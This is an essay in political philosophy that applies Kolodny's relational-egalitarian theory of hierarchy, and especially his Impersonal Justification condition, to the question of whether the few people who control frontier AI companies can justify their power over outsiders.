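# Impersonal justification for concentrated control of frontier AI

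## Why power over others needs a justification

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and within each company a few people make the final decisions about how the systems work and who may use them. These people commonly defend their position by arguing either that wider control would make a catastrophe more likely or that someone worse would take the lead if they gave it up. Both defences assume that such power needs to be justified, which is less obvious than it sounds, because companies such as piano makers sell useful products to willing customers without anyone asking their leaders to justify their power over those customers.

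Relational egalitarians, a school of political philosophers, have an account of when power needs defending. They care about how people stand towards one another, not only how much each person has. In his review of *The Pecking Order* (2023), by the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny, Wilson (2024) traces the current debate to a 1999 article by Elizabeth Anderson. He credits Kolodny with the most systematic account so far of what social inequality is. Kolodny's own cases are states and workplaces, so applying his view to AI developers extends it, and in places it fits them only loosely.

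### What control of frontier AI consists of

Whoever controls a frontier AI system decides how much computing power to use for training the next model, which data to train it on and which abilities to aim for. They also decide who gets access. A company can offer a model to the general public, to paying firms or to a few chosen testers, or it can publish the model's learned parameters (its "weights") so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Through training and usage rules, the company determines which requests the model refuses and how it handles disputed questions, for every user at once. The company can also keep a model internal and use it for its own research long before outsiders can use it or even know that it exists.

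The people who make these decisions, here called the holders, are founders, chief executives, directors and controlling shareholders. Users and the wider public do not choose them. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, runs it, and owns shares with extra votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. Sam Altman runs OpenAI under a board that dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, where a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects part of the board.

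There is an asymmetry of power between a holder and an outsider, meaning that the holder can affect the outsider's life in ways the outsider cannot match. For example, a holder can withdraw a model on which a small firm has built its whole product, which would hurt the firm far more than the firm's owner could hurt the holder by cancelling a subscription.

### Three kinds of claim

What, if anything, is wrong with such an asymmetry? In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, written while the book was still in progress, Kolodny sorts the claims people may make on one another into three kinds.

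A claim to improvement is a claim on another person to make the claimant's situation better, for instance by providing clean water or an education, when that person can do so without too great a burden on themselves and without unfairness to others. Kolodny uses "improvement" broadly, to include refraining from making things worse. The claim rests on the claimant's interest in doing well in absolute terms, so how well other people do matters only when a benefactor has to choose fairly between helping one person and helping another.

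A right against invasion is a constraint. Others may not use a person's body, and perhaps not their property, even to bring about a greater good.

For Kolodny, a claim against inferiority is a claim not to stand beneath another natural person in an ongoing social hierarchy. Such a hierarchy can consist in unequal power, in unequal authority (one person gives commands that others generally obey) or in unequal regard, such as respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests. Power to withhold goods from people, or to shape the surroundings in which they live, is enough, even if it doesn't threaten anyone's body or belongings. This matters for AI because holders have authority over their employees but not over anyone else. Their power over outsiders consists in withholding goods and shaping surroundings. Replying to a critic in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic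 Representation*, Kolodny (2025) goes further, arguing that people with more opportunity than others to influence the shared frameworks within which everybody lives thereby have greater power over those others. A system that answers questions for a large part of the public looks like such a framework.

A hypothetical AI company that is ideally generous shows what the claim against inferiority adds. Its systems are safe and they work. It gives access to everyone who would benefit, free of charge to those who cannot pay, and it compensates the people whose jobs its systems replace. It never touches anyone's person, property or private data without consent. So nobody has an unmet claim to improvement against the company, and nobody has suffered an invasion. Still, five people decide every year what the next system will do, and everyone else arranges their lives around the result.

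On Kolodny's view, there is still something to object to. The example copies his argument about the state, which Wilson sets out. We can imagine an ideal state that satisfies every claim to improvement, yet most people think that even this state owes its subjects a justification. Kolodny's explanation is that the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away," is other people with vastly superior power over us. He rejects the more obvious explanation, that states use force, partly because he thinks most of the force an ideal state used would be justified defence, and partly because, as Sharp (2023) reports in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, the demand for a justification would arise even in a state that used no force. Because his argument rests on hierarchy rather than force, it can also apply to AI companies, which have no police.

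Kolodny describes the power of the state as final and inescapable, whereas an AI company operates under laws it did not write and against competitors it does not control. Someone who is sure that an ideal state would owe them a justification may be much less sure that a generous AI company would. Kolodny's view leaves room for that difference, because the complaint against such power comes in degrees. The complaint is also only "pro tanto", meaning that it has some weight but a good enough answer can meet it.

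### A complaint against people

In his workplace paper, Kolodny treats it as a category mistake to ask whether a person is the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. Only natural persons can rank above or below one another. It follows that nobody is inferior to OpenAI. If decisions made there put outsiders in an inferior position, those outsiders are inferior to Altman, the directors, and anyone else with a real say. This can be true even when those people act as a group. Kolodny remarks that when a family owns a slave collectively, the slave may be inferior to each member. By the same reasoning, an AI system would not be anyone's superior either, and a holder of power who let a model make the decisions would still be the person to complain about.

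People can also have grievances against the company itself. Kolodny accepts that collective agents can invade people's rights or leave them worse off than they are entitled to be, as a company does when it sells an unsafe product. Compensation or a better product can settle such a grievance, but not a complaint about inferiority, which concerns how some people stand in relation to others.

Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that this focus on individuals is too narrow. Drawing on Dorothea Gädeke, she argues that social structures can systematically disempower people even when no identifiable superior stands over them, and that Kolodny's account is poorly suited to explaining what is wrong in such cases. In his reply, Kolodny distinguishes having power *over* someone from having greater power *in comparison with* someone. Bondage, with one master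 over one bondsman, is the extreme case of power over someone, while caste is the extreme case of greater comparative power. A member of a low caste may have no particular master, but each member of the higher caste has power over others in their society that she lacks, so each counts as her superior.

The reply applies rather well to AI. A user may not know who decided that a model should refuse her question, and perhaps no single person did. But she still lives in a society where a small set of people can influence what such models do for everyone, while she cannot. These people are also easier to name than the people who maintain a sexist norm, which is the sort of case Gädeke discusses.

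Republican philosophers instead argue that the wrong lies in the freedom people lose by depending on another's will. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) restates this position in answer to Kolodny.

### What the claim rests on

The philosopher Daniel Sharp finds much of Kolodny's book compelling but thinks it has a gap near its foundation. Claims to improvement rest on a familiar interest, the interest in leading a flourishing life, but Kolodny names no interest on which claims against inferiority rest. Sharp finds this odd, especially because these claims are so complicated. Receiving less respect than others and being subject to someone's greater power are rather different misfortunes, and Sharp asks why one basic complaint should cover both and why the same conditions should answer it in either case. He admits, "with some embarrassment", that he does not know what a deeper justification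 would look like. It might appeal to the damage that hierarchies do to agency and flourishing, or to the respect that people owe one another. Kolodny doubts that claims against inferiority can be reduced to anything of this kind.

Kolodny can reply indirectly. In *The Pecking Order*, a short essay that shares its title with his book, Kolodny (2024) lists convictions that he thinks nobody can fully explain without an objection to hierarchy, including that officials should not be corrupt, that discrimination is wrong, and that people are entitled to an equal say in how they are governed. He asks doubtful readers to work through several of these before deciding, because the case is cumulative.

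Kolodny gives the example of a boss who can allocate up to four hours of overtime and has no business reason to prefer one allocation over another. Two workers, alike in every relevant way, both want the hours. If the boss gives neither of them any, neither has much to complain about. If he gives two hours to one and none to the other, one worker is better off and nobody is worse off, but most people find this more objectionable. According to Kolodny, this is because the worker who got nothing is now subject to the boss's superior power, which the boss uses as he likes. He points out that a similar act between strangers is harmless, since a driver who picks up one hitchhiker does not owe the next one a lift.

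As Wilson notes, denying that social inequality matters would mean abandoning many deeply held convictions. That is a strong reason to take the claims seriously, but it does not identify the missing interest. Sharp notes that we could instead revise the convictions to fit the best available foundation. The choice affects whether the people who control the generous AI company owe a further justification for their power. Suppose that hierarchy is bad only because it oppresses people or wears down their self-respect. If the company's rule had no such effects, its generosity would have answered the complaint, and they would owe nothing further. But if Kolodny is right that hierarchy is objectionable in itself, they owe a justification however well things turn out.

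### Tempering factors

Every society needs some inequalities of power, and Kolodny does not object to all of them. He holds that certain conditions, which he calls "tempering factors", make an asymmetry count less as objectionable inferiority, or not count at all. (The workplace paper calls them "correctives".) Bondage and caste are so bad because almost nothing tempers them. A teacher's power over a pupil is a clear example of a tempered asymmetry. The teacher sets and marks the pupil's work, and the pupil has no such power in return. But as Icardi explains, the pupil need have no complaint, because there are limits to what a teacher may demand. For example, a teacher cannot tell a pupil whom to marry.

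The limit on what a teacher may demand is one of the *primary* tempering factors, which mostly work by keeping the asymmetry of power small. Others restrict the asymmetry to a time and place, as with flight attendants and passengers, or to a single encounter. Another is escapability, since power matters little if a person can avoid it without giving anything up. Wilson also mentions equal standing in some other recognised relationship, such as being fellow citizens.

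Holders of frontier AI can point out that a user who dislikes one chatbot can close it and open another. Kolodny himself contrasts bosses with traders in a market, who strike a bargain and go their separate ways, and a subscription looks more like a bargain than a job. For a casual user, this may be enough to answer the complaint about the holders' power.

It works less well for other people. The relation continues beyond a single encounter, because the holder keeps deciding what the product does after the customer has paid for it. Leaving one developer for another means moving from one small group of holders to another. A person who has never used a chatbot may still have her job application sorted by one, and she cannot escape the danger if a release goes badly wrong. The content of the holder's power also has few limits, because a general-purpose system is designed to be useful for nearly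 everything. A holder and a user may be fellow citizens with one vote each, but Kolodny's own account of democracy calls for limits on inequality of wealth because wealth converts into influence.

Kolodny proposes *secondary* tempering factors for power that we can't reduce to a harmless level, or have good reason not to reduce. He developed them for the state and applies some of them to the firm. Several concern offices, which are positions defined by certain decisions, made by certain processes, with certain effects on others. These factors are meant to separate the office from its occupant, so that people are subject to the office and less, or not at all, to the person who holds it. Impersonal Justification requires the office to serve reasons that get no extra weight from the occupant's own interests, projects and relationships. Least Discretion requires the occupant to use no more discretion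 than those reasons call for. Equal Influence requires that the people subject to the power have an equal opportunity to affect how officials use it.

None of these factors has to be sufficient by itself, and sometimes one alone achieves very little. Sharp observes that a million bondsmen who elect their next master are still in bondage. For the holders of frontier AI, the relevant question is whether the other factors could suffice without democracy, because outsiders have nothing like an equal influence over what the holders do. Sharp reads Kolodny as leaving that question open. If they could, the holders' case would depend mostly on Impersonal Justification, and their most promising attempts to meet it are the arguments from catastrophe and from worse rivals.

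## What counts as an impersonal reason

Holders who appeal to catastrophe or to worse rivals at least offer reasons that seem to concern everybody. Whether these reasons are impersonal in Kolodny's sense depends on his brief definition in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*. To a first approximation, an impersonal reason does not rest on the agent's own interests, projects or relationships "as such". Kolodny writes that the pronoun "my" can add no weight, so a holder's interests can still count, but only in the way that anybody's do.

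He does not think personal reasons are bad. If a parent passes up a chance to help a neighbour's child because her own child needs her, the neighbour may have no complaint. But she could not justify having power over the neighbour by saying that it gets her own child more attention. At most she could argue that it gets some child more attention, and that reason would apply equally if the attention went to the neighbour's child.

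Kolodny agrees that everyone has personal reasons, just as every parent may favour her own child, but denies that this makes the reasons impersonal. If a person has reason to advance a project because it is hers, she has reason to favour it over other people's projects. She would have no reason to favour it if all that mattered were that it is somebody's, since every other project is somebody's too. Two rival founders, for example, may each have the same kind of reason to want their own company to win, but neither reason gives an outsider any ground for preferring one founder to the other.

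The main remaining impersonal reason is the public interest. Kolodny uses the phrase for a situation in which nobody in "some relevant group" has an unmet claim to improvement against the agent in question. Roughly, the agent could not make anyone in the group better off without being unfair to someone else. Kolodny assumes, rather than argues, that this is the principal impersonal reason. The assumption is plausible because the public interest includes everyone's interests and gives the agent's own interests no extra weight. A large gain to some people also does not cancel an unfair loss to others, so the public interest is not a sum of benefits.

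Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy* (2025), a dissertation that criticises Kolodny's book from an anarchist standpoint, lists two other impersonal reasons that Kolodny accepts: protecting people from invasion, and keeping them out of relations of inferiority in other areas of life. The holders of frontier AI can appeal to both. They might keep a model away from terrorists to prevent invasions, or away from a would-be dictator to prevent a worse hierarchy.

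### Separating the office from its occupant

It is not obvious why the kind of reason should affect whether people are inferior to anyone. A good reason for an operation makes the pain worth bearing without reducing it. Kolodny claims that tempering factors work more like an anaesthetic, in that they reduce the inferiority itself rather than outweighing it or compensating people for it.

His argument relies on the premise that only natural persons can rank above or below one another. Power can also attach to an office. If an office exists only because it serves impersonal reasons, the occupant's own interests and attachments do not explain why other people are subject to it. If the occupant also keeps to Least Discretion, her decisions do not express her private purposes either. People are still subject to the office, but they cannot be inferior to it, because it is not a natural person.

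A driving examiner, for example, can fail a candidate, but he has no such power over her. If she fails him for going through a red light, he has no reason to feel beneath her, because any competent examiner would have done the same. But if she fails him because he once left her sister, he learns that his licence depends on her in particular.

Kolodny takes the distinction between office and occupant from a long tradition that includes Max Weber and, more recently, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. Ripstein holds that officials may act only for the purposes of their mandate. Sharp notes that the book classes Impersonal Justification among the "vertical" tempering factors, which concern the relation between people and those with power over them. The "horizontal" factors protect equality among citizens.

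Kolodny's Nepotistic Promotion case shows how demanding the condition is. Without any business justification, a boss promotes his nephew instead of an employee who would be far better at the job. The employee has an ordinary claim to improvement, since the promotion would have made her better off and been unfair to nobody. But Kolodny's workplace paper points out that this claim doesn't explain why the boss can say so little in his own defence.

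A private citizen may often decline to do some good for the public because it would reduce her income or because her own nephew needs help with his résumé. The boss has the same sort of reason, since his nephew will struggle without the job, but it carries little or no weight. Similarly, a state official who refuses a bribe gives up income, and nobody thinks that this loss would have excused him for taking it. In all three cases, the public interest conflicts with a private one, but only the boss and the official are using power over other people.

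Kolodny calls officeholders' stricter duty the Duty to Execute, and derives it from Impersonal Justification. An office that its occupant could use to help his nephews would serve impersonal reasons less well than an otherwise similar office that he could not use that way. It would also leave employees subject to him as the nephews' uncle, rather than as a manager. The argument extends fairly directly to AI. If a chief executive gives a friend's start-up access to a new model before a hospital that would make better use of it, his loyalty to the friend is a genuine reason, but it cannot justify using his power over access in this way.

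Valliere accepts that offices should meet both Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion, but he finds the separation of office from occupant "philosophically fishy". He raises this objection while discussing Least Discretion, but it threatens both factors because both depend on that separation. In his view, an office consists partly of procedures and habits, and the same habits help to make its occupant who she is. People who hold a role for long enough come to identify with it. They carry its habits into the rest of their lives, sometimes after leaving the post, and pass them on to people who never held it. Valliere concludes that we should simply admit that office and occupant overlap.

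Kolodny could accept much of this. In answering a different critic, he grants that people's cultural environment shapes them. The separation depends on which reasons govern the use of the power, not on whether the job changes the person who holds it. After twenty years on the bench, a judge may become overly cautious in her private life and still decide her cases on the law. Her habits may even make her better at ignoring her private preferences.

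The objection is stronger when the office becomes one of the occupant's own projects. She then has a personal reason to preserve and enlarge it, and may experience this reason as devotion to the mission. In AI companies, the occupant's purposes also shape the office. Unlike a judge, who steps into an office that other people designed, the founder of an AI company often writes its mission, recruits its first directors and decides what her own job includes. Her mandate is then hard to separate from her own purposes. This does not refute Kolodny, who allows that the separation comes in degrees, but there may be little separation at a company still run by its founder.

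### The boss and the bystander

To apply Impersonal Justification to the workplace, Kolodny needs an impersonal reason for having bosses at all. He finds one in the economic theory of the firm, which Ronald Coase began in 1937. Coase asked why production takes place inside firms, under someone's direction, when people could instead buy and sell each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market is expensive, because the parties have to negotiate every task and no contract can foresee everything that might come up. It is often cheaper for a worker to agree, for a certain wage and within certain limits, to let the employer decide later what the contract left open.

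Later economists added further reasons. Oliver Williamson pointed out that when people have invested in skills or equipment of little use elsewhere, others can take advantage of them by demanding to renegotiate. The prospect of such disputes discourages investment, so it helps to have someone who can settle them. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz emphasised monitoring. When several people carry a wardrobe downstairs, it is hard to tell who is doing the lifting, and without a supervisor some of them will slack. Kolodny adds that the workers themselves may want a supervisor, since without one they could be stuck with low effort and low wages when each of them would prefer to work harder and earn more.

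These are impersonal reasons because the gains in efficiency can benefit everyone. But Kolodny's final test is whether the boss's decisions serve the public interest, not whether a single firm produces efficiently. The public interest includes fairness to the workers, and it may be unfair to ask people to risk injury or death so that fish is slightly cheaper.

Valliere objects that this line of argument assumes a competitive market. It may show that such a market works better with bosses than without them, but it does not apply to economies that organise production in some other way. He also cites Cornelius Castoriadis, who thought that bosses obstruct production by giving workers ever more to do and ever less power to do it. Valliere is right that Coase's argument compares only two arrangements. That weakens it as a defence of capitalism, but it can still explain why a company in an existing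 market needs managers.

An AI company needs managers as much as any other firm, so Kolodny's argument covers its employees. It does not extend easily to anyone else. The boss's office exists to settle what an employment contract leaves open, and people who never joined the company have no such contract. Customers do have a contract with it, but they have bought a service and have not agreed to take orders. The cost of negotiating every task can explain why an engineer should run the experiment her manager chooses, but not why that manager should decide what a model tells schoolchildren in another country about a disputed border.

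Outsiders also benefit when a well-run company makes better and cheaper AI, and the public interest includes the interests of consumers. A holder can cite this as a good impersonal reason for the company to exist and for its managers to manage. The power over outsiders is a separate asymmetry, though, and needs its own reason. An efficient car factory needs foremen, for example, but the savings they bring would not entitle the manufacturer to set the speed limit.

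Kolodny compares bosses with states by contrasting a dispatcher, who tells drivers where to go and when to arrive, with traffic regulations, which let motorists travel safely to destinations they choose. If we extend his contrast to AI, the rules that a developer builds into a widely used model look more like traffic regulations, because they apply to people with many different purposes, most of whom do not work for the company. If so, the developer's position towards outsiders resembles a public official's more than a boss's, and the theory of the firm is the wrong place to look for its justification.

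One passage in the workplace paper counts against this extension. Kolodny notes that ride-hailing platforms can use their bargaining power to lower drivers' pay and shift risks onto them, but he treats these problems mostly as failures to meet claims to improvement, and doubts that the platforms have introduced new relations of inferiority. Holders could argue that their power over outsiders is likewise an economic matter, to be settled by fair prices and good service. But Kolodny reaches his conclusion by comparing the platforms' drivers with traditional taxi drivers, whose fares and terms of service were already regulated. The equivalent comparison is less clear for a company whose systems answer questions, write software and screen job applications.

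### Five hard cases

A reason for holding power can be personal even when the aim is unselfish. Suppose a founder has spent twenty years trying to make AI safe, and believes that losing control of her company would destroy her life's work. The fact that it is *her* life's work is a personal reason for keeping her in charge. If somebody else would carry it on equally well, her departure would be a loss to her but not to the public. The importance of safe AI is an impersonal reason. Her ability may be one too, if she is better at the job than anyone else available, because the same ability would count equally in favor of anyone else who had it.

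Kolodny wonders whether owners of small businesses may give personal reasons more weight, for instance by hiring their relatives first and firing them last, but he leaves the question open. Even if they may, a founder could hardly claim the same freedom at a company whose products reach hundreds of millions of people.

Profits are hard to classify because the same money can provide both personal and impersonal reasons. Suppose that control of a frontier model makes a chief executive rich, and that the company's profits also fund pensions, taxes and medical research. He cannot defend his power by pointing out that some of the money goes to him, but his gain still counts as much as anyone else's. Kolodny lists lower returns for investors among the costs that we must weigh fairly against better working conditions. The benefits to other people also count, but they support the chief executive's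 control only to the extent that they depend on it. If the company would pay the same taxes and fund the same research under broader control, they are reasons to have the company, but not to have him in charge. To use profits in an impersonal justification, we have to remove the extra weight he gives to his own share and see whether the remaining reasons are sufficient. Whether he is actually motivated by his own share or by the benefits to others is a separate question.

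Whether "my country should lead in AI" gives an impersonal reason depends on whom the speaker is addressing. A health minister can spend her budget only on residents of her country without acting on a personal reason. Kolodny defines the public interest relative to a group, and his example is the people within a state's jurisdiction. The minister and the people she governs share the country, so "my country" does not favour her over them. But when an American chief executive tells a user in Kenya that America should lead because it is his country, he appeals to a relationship to America that the user does not share.

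Kolodny does not explain how to choose the relevant group. Since the justification has to address the people subject to the power, the group should presumably include all of them, and for frontier AI that means people in nearly every country. The chief executive could instead argue that countries with free elections and independent courts should lead. This reason is impersonal because any country could have those features. But if his own country lost its independent courts, he would have to prefer a country that had kept them, which he may not want to do.

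Someone who thinks her own values are best presents a harder problem. She usually thinks they would be correct even if she had never heard of them, not that they are best because they are hers. By Kolodny's definition this reason can be impersonal, but a rival with the opposite values can offer a reason of the same form. Even a fanatic can give a reason that doesn't refer to herself, so an impersonal reason need not be neutral or true.

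The public interest offers some protection, because Kolodny understands improvement in terms of people's "choice situation", meaning how their chances of a fulfilling life depend on what they choose. He also describes a liberal state's laws as helping citizens pursue their own ends. A holder who trains a model to steer its users towards her ideal of a good life does not obviously improve their choice situation, even if the ideal is good. She would have to show that the steering leaves them better placed to live well by their own choices.

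Concern for future generations seems the least personal reason of all, unless the speaker means his own descendants, but it can still support an arrangement that is unfair to someone. Kolodny's framework can include people who are not yet alive, but it limits what their interests can justify. In a footnote he suggests that people in a past century might have had a claim to improvement if they were poor because of excessive saving that benefits us now. By the same reasoning, benefits to a larger number of people later would not justify every sacrifice a holder might impose on people today.

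Claims to improvement belong to particular individuals, which complicates appeals to the risk of human extinction. Everyone alive at the time of a catastrophe would have a claim against whoever could have prevented it, but people who never came to exist would not. A holder who appeals to trillions of possible future lives is therefore going beyond the public interest as Kolodny defines it. This appeal may still be legitimate, because he calls the public interest the principal impersonal reason, not the only one. But it needs its own defence, whereas an appeal to the interest that eight billion living people have in staying alive does not.

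### Raz and Scanlon

Two better-known accounts also justify unequal positions without appealing to the advantage of the people who hold them. One is the "service conception" of authority, which Joseph Raz set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, the normal way to show that one person has legitimate authority over another is to show that the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first's directives than by relying on her own judgement. For example, an amateur sailor should obey a harbour pilot because she already has reason to avoid the rocks and he knows where they are.

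Raz's account concerns authority, which holders of frontier AI mostly lack over outsiders. It also starts from the reasons of the person who obeys. Suppose a developer removes some biological knowledge from a model because a few users would make weapons with it. A vaccine researcher would have used the knowledge well, so the restriction may not help her comply better with her own reasons. The developer's power could still have an impersonal justification, since the restriction might protect everyone else.

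Conversely, authority can satisfy Raz's account but not Kolodny's. A landowner might know so much about farming that his tenants do better by obeying him in the fields. He could meet Raz's condition for directing the farm work, even though he inherited his position and keeps it for the glory of his family. Kolodny would still object, because the tenants are subject to the landowner personally and not to an office that serves impersonal reasons.

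T. M. Scanlon's account is closer to Kolodny's. In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), Scanlon argues that a satisfactory answer to people who complain that an institution has left them with less than others must show three things: there is a good justification for having an institution that produces such inequalities, the process that gave others more was fair, and the people complaining had an adequate opportunity to do well in it. The first requirement resembles Impersonal Justification, since those who have more cannot meet it merely by saying that they like having more.

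But this three-part answer mainly addresses people who have less, and Kolodny is concerned with people who are under someone. Scanlon recognises the difference and treats the control that some people gain over others' lives as a separate objection to inequality. The difference matters most for the parts of his answer about fair process and opportunity. Kolodny thinks opportunity can temper a hierarchy, but in the workplace paper he specifies that he means a lasting freedom to leave it, not an equal chance at the outset of ending up on top. If a lottery gave everyone an equal chance of becoming master, all but one of them would still end up with a master. Likewise, a fair and open contest among AI start-ups might justify the winners' wealth to the founders who lost, but it would not justify the winners' power over those founders or the public.

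## The comparison with less unequal arrangements

An impersonal reason for having power is not enough to justify it, because another arrangement might serve that reason just as well. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny's Impersonal Justification therefore requires the office to serve impersonal reasons at least as well as every alternative, and better than every alternative that lacks a similar asymmetry of power.

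An office passes only if it serves impersonal reasons at least as well as every available alternative, and better than every available alternative that lacks a similar asymmetry.

Suppose a village has to share out water in a dry summer. It could appoint an official to decide how much each farm gets, or the farmers could follow a fixed rota. If the rota wastes a lot of water, the villagers have an impersonal reason to appoint the official. If both methods work equally well, the office isn't justified, because the rota does the same job without placing the farmers under anyone. If the choice were instead between two equally powerful offices that worked equally well, the tie wouldn't rule out either of them.

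The preference for equality only breaks ties in Kolodny's comparison. The office must do at least as well as every alternative, so it already fails if it does worse than a less unequal one. Requiring it to do strictly better than less unequal alternatives therefore excludes only the case where it does equally well. This fits his reason for wanting an impersonal justification. If an asymmetry of power achieves nothing that people could not have without it, impersonal reasons do not explain why they are subject to it.

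### Four ways to control one system

Suppose a frontier system could be controlled by one company, by three companies subject to outside inspection, or by a public consortium run by several governments. Its developer could instead publish the weights without restrictions. Each arrangement carries some risk of a catastrophe within ten years, and they are otherwise equally good.

| Arrangement | Ten-year risk of catastrophe | Total after adding a 2-point risk of abuse by a sole holder |
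|---|---|---|
| One company | 4% | 6% |
| Three audited companies | 4% | 4% |
| Public consortium | 5% | 5% |
| Unrestricted release | 12% | 12% |

Setting aside the last column for now, the single company does strictly better than the consortium and unrestricted release, but only ties with the three companies. If control by three companies is similarly unequal, the single company passes despite the tie. If control by three companies is less unequal, the single company fails and the three companies pass instead. The verdict depends on similarity only because the two risks are equal. If the three companies' risk were 4.1%, the single company would pass either way, and if it were 3.9%, the single company would fail either way.

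Kolodny does not say how to measure similarity. What a holder can do to an outsider is a more useful measure than the number of holders, since if five people control each company, the choice is between five holders and fifteen in a world of eight billion. A hospital refused by the only developer has nowhere else to go, but if there are three developers, it can try the other two. Auditors who can stop a release also take that decision away from the holders. So three companies are plausibly a less unequal arrangement if they really compete and their auditors have real powers, but not if they agree on their terms with one another and can dismiss their auditors.

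Holders have an incentive to define "similarly unequal" loosely. They may correctly point out that a public consortium also puts somebody in charge, but officials whom voters can remove have less power over those voters than a founder whom nobody can remove. If holders counted the consortium as similarly unequal anyway, the only less unequal alternative left would be unrestricted release, which a single company at 4% easily beats.

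The example so far leaves out what the people in charge might do with a system that nobody else has. Suppose there is a 2-point risk that a sole holder would use it for something as bad as the catastrophe, such as overthrowing a government, and that auditors, rivals or voters would prevent this under the other arrangements. The single company's total rises to 6%, which is worse than the totals for the three companies and the consortium, so it fails however we measure similarity. Even a 1-point risk of abuse would make it fail, because it would then do worse than the three companies and only as well as the consortium.

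Republicans such as Pettit would object to the holder's ability to abuse the system even if they were certain that she never would. Kolodny disagrees. He thinks people can legitimately be concerned about what they can predict will actually happen, not about everything that someone could do. On his account, it is right to treat abuse as a probability. But by the same reasoning, a holder who warns of other people's misuse must also estimate the probability of her own.

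### Whether a small gain is enough

Suppose now that nobody can arrange for three companies to share control, and that the risk of abuse is zero. The single company scores one point higher than the consortium. Can a one-point advantage justify any amount of inequality?

Read literally, Kolodny's comparison implies that concentrated control can at least satisfy Impersonal Justification. The amount of inequality helps to sort the alternatives, but it is never weighed against the gain. A dynasty that owned the system forever would also satisfy Impersonal Justification, provided it kept the risk at 3.9% and every alternative did worse.

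The value of a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill all eight billion, the reduction prevents 80 million expected deaths and lowers each person's chance of dying by one percentage point. For a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people, the same reduction prevents 1,000 expected deaths. That is still serious, but it is less clear that people should accept a ruling dynasty to achieve it.

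Some inequality can count against a company's control of frontier AI in this comparison. Kolodny accepts that protecting people from inferiority in other areas of life is an impersonal reason, so using the AI to buy elections would weaken the case for the company's control. The company's own power over outsiders is harder to include. How much that power should count depends on how objectionable it is, which depends on whether it is tempered, and that is what we were using the comparison to find out.

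Passing the comparison would not answer every objection to the dynasty. Valliere lists eight secondary tempering factors in Kolodny's book, and the dynasty would do badly on several, including accountability to the people under its power. Those people could admit that the dynasty makes them safer and still have a complaint, which the gain in safety might outweigh but would not remove.

In the workplace paper, however, Kolodny suggests that it "suffices" if power is in fact exercised in accordance with Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion. If so, a dynasty that used no unnecessary discretion would leave nobody with a complaint about inferiority. But he makes this remark while arguing, against republicans, that unused possibilities don't matter, and he is not asking whether a small gain can make up for the absence of every other safeguard. It would therefore be a mistake to rest a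 defence of permanent private rule on it.

In practice, nobody can estimate such risks to within a percentage point. A holder might still satisfy Kolodny's condition without being able to prove it, because the condition concerns how well an office actually serves impersonal reasons. Not knowing which of two arrangements is safer also differs from knowing that they are equally safe. But in either case, the holder cannot honestly tell outsiders that her power makes them safer than a less unequal arrangement would.

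### Which alternatives are available

Every human institution does worse than some imaginary one, so the comparison has to be with arrangements that people could bring about. Kolodny says the office must do well "against the relevant background", but does not specify what belongs to it.

If the comparison treats present circumstances as fixed, the people who control a leading AI company will pass it easily. No consortium of governments currently has the chips, engineers and trained models to replace the company, but this is partly because the company has them. The people in control could license the model, lend their engineers or support a law that set up a public body. They could also spend money to defeat that law and then cite the lack of a public body to justify their control.

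The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated this kind of argument with a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that he will return this child only if the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family could give them the same advice in good faith, but the kidnapper cannot offer it as a justification, because he makes the second premise true. Similarly, when a chief executive calls public control unworkable because her company would never share its model, the obstacle she describes is the company's own decision.

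The background should therefore include facts that the holders cannot change, such as the price of chips and the laws of physics, but exclude their own choices. Some cases lie in between, as when a chief executive is willing to share control but her main shareholder would replace her if she tried. She is constrained, but the shareholder, who is also a holder, is not. If we treat a company's holders as a group, none of them can use the others as an excuse.

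If a consortium would take five years to set up and the transition would be dangerous, the holders may be right to keep control until the consortium is ready, but this would not justify obstructing its creation.

Some alternatives need no new institution. Kolodny's argument against nepotism compares an office with a version of itself that the boss cannot use to help his nephews. By the same method, a company has to be compared with slightly altered versions of itself, such as one whose releases an outside body can veto. The altered company would have the same chips and staff, so the people who control the company could hardly say that the change was infeasible.

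### Who has to prove what

Valliere calls Kolodny's comparison "a fairly explosive stipulation" that Kolodny mentions casually and never takes up again. Valliere thinks it puts the burden of proof on anyone who defends a hierarchy, and that Kolodny does not meet it. Kolodny never says whether there are alternatives to the offices of the state, or how well they would work. Valliere draws on the philosopher Paul McLaughlin, who criticises what he calls the pragmatic argument for the state, that centralised, hierarchical decisions work better than anything else at getting whatever we want. McLaughlin objects that people who argue this way simply assume that what they know works better than what they don't.

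The charge is partly unfair, since Coase's argument for bosses did compare them with the market. A condition can also be correct even if its author has not checked who meets it. Valliere grants that Kolodny is right about the condition, "though perhaps accidentally". He objects instead to how little anyone does to apply it.

The best reply on Kolodny's behalf is to accept the burden of proof but limit it. Nobody can examine every possible arrangement, and a village that needs a water official can't put off appointing one while it tries. A defender of a hierarchy should examine the alternatives that people have worked out in reasonable detail, along with obvious changes to her own proposal, and show that they do worse. She may also count the danger of trying something new against them, especially where a failure would be irreversible.

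That danger usually counts in favour of existing institutions, which is why McLaughlin is suspicious of appeals to it. But it gives little support to the holders of frontier AI, because private control of such systems is nearly as untried as a public consortium. Companies have had highly capable general-purpose systems for only a few years, whereas states have centuries of experience.

Valliere also worries that we miss the larger structure if we test offices one at a time. Too many local hierarchies, he argues, make a whole society hierarchical. His point applies to AI companies. Three companies might each argue correctly that their own withdrawal would make nobody safer while the other two remained, yet the world could still be worse off than if a consortium replaced all three.

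Kolodny can deal with this by applying the comparison to the companies as a group. In his 2025 replies, he says that the natural remedy for unequal influence over shared frameworks is to give people equal influence over them. He is answering a different critic there, but the reply shows that he does not have to take each office's surroundings as given. It is therefore not enough for a holder to show only that her own company should not quit alone.

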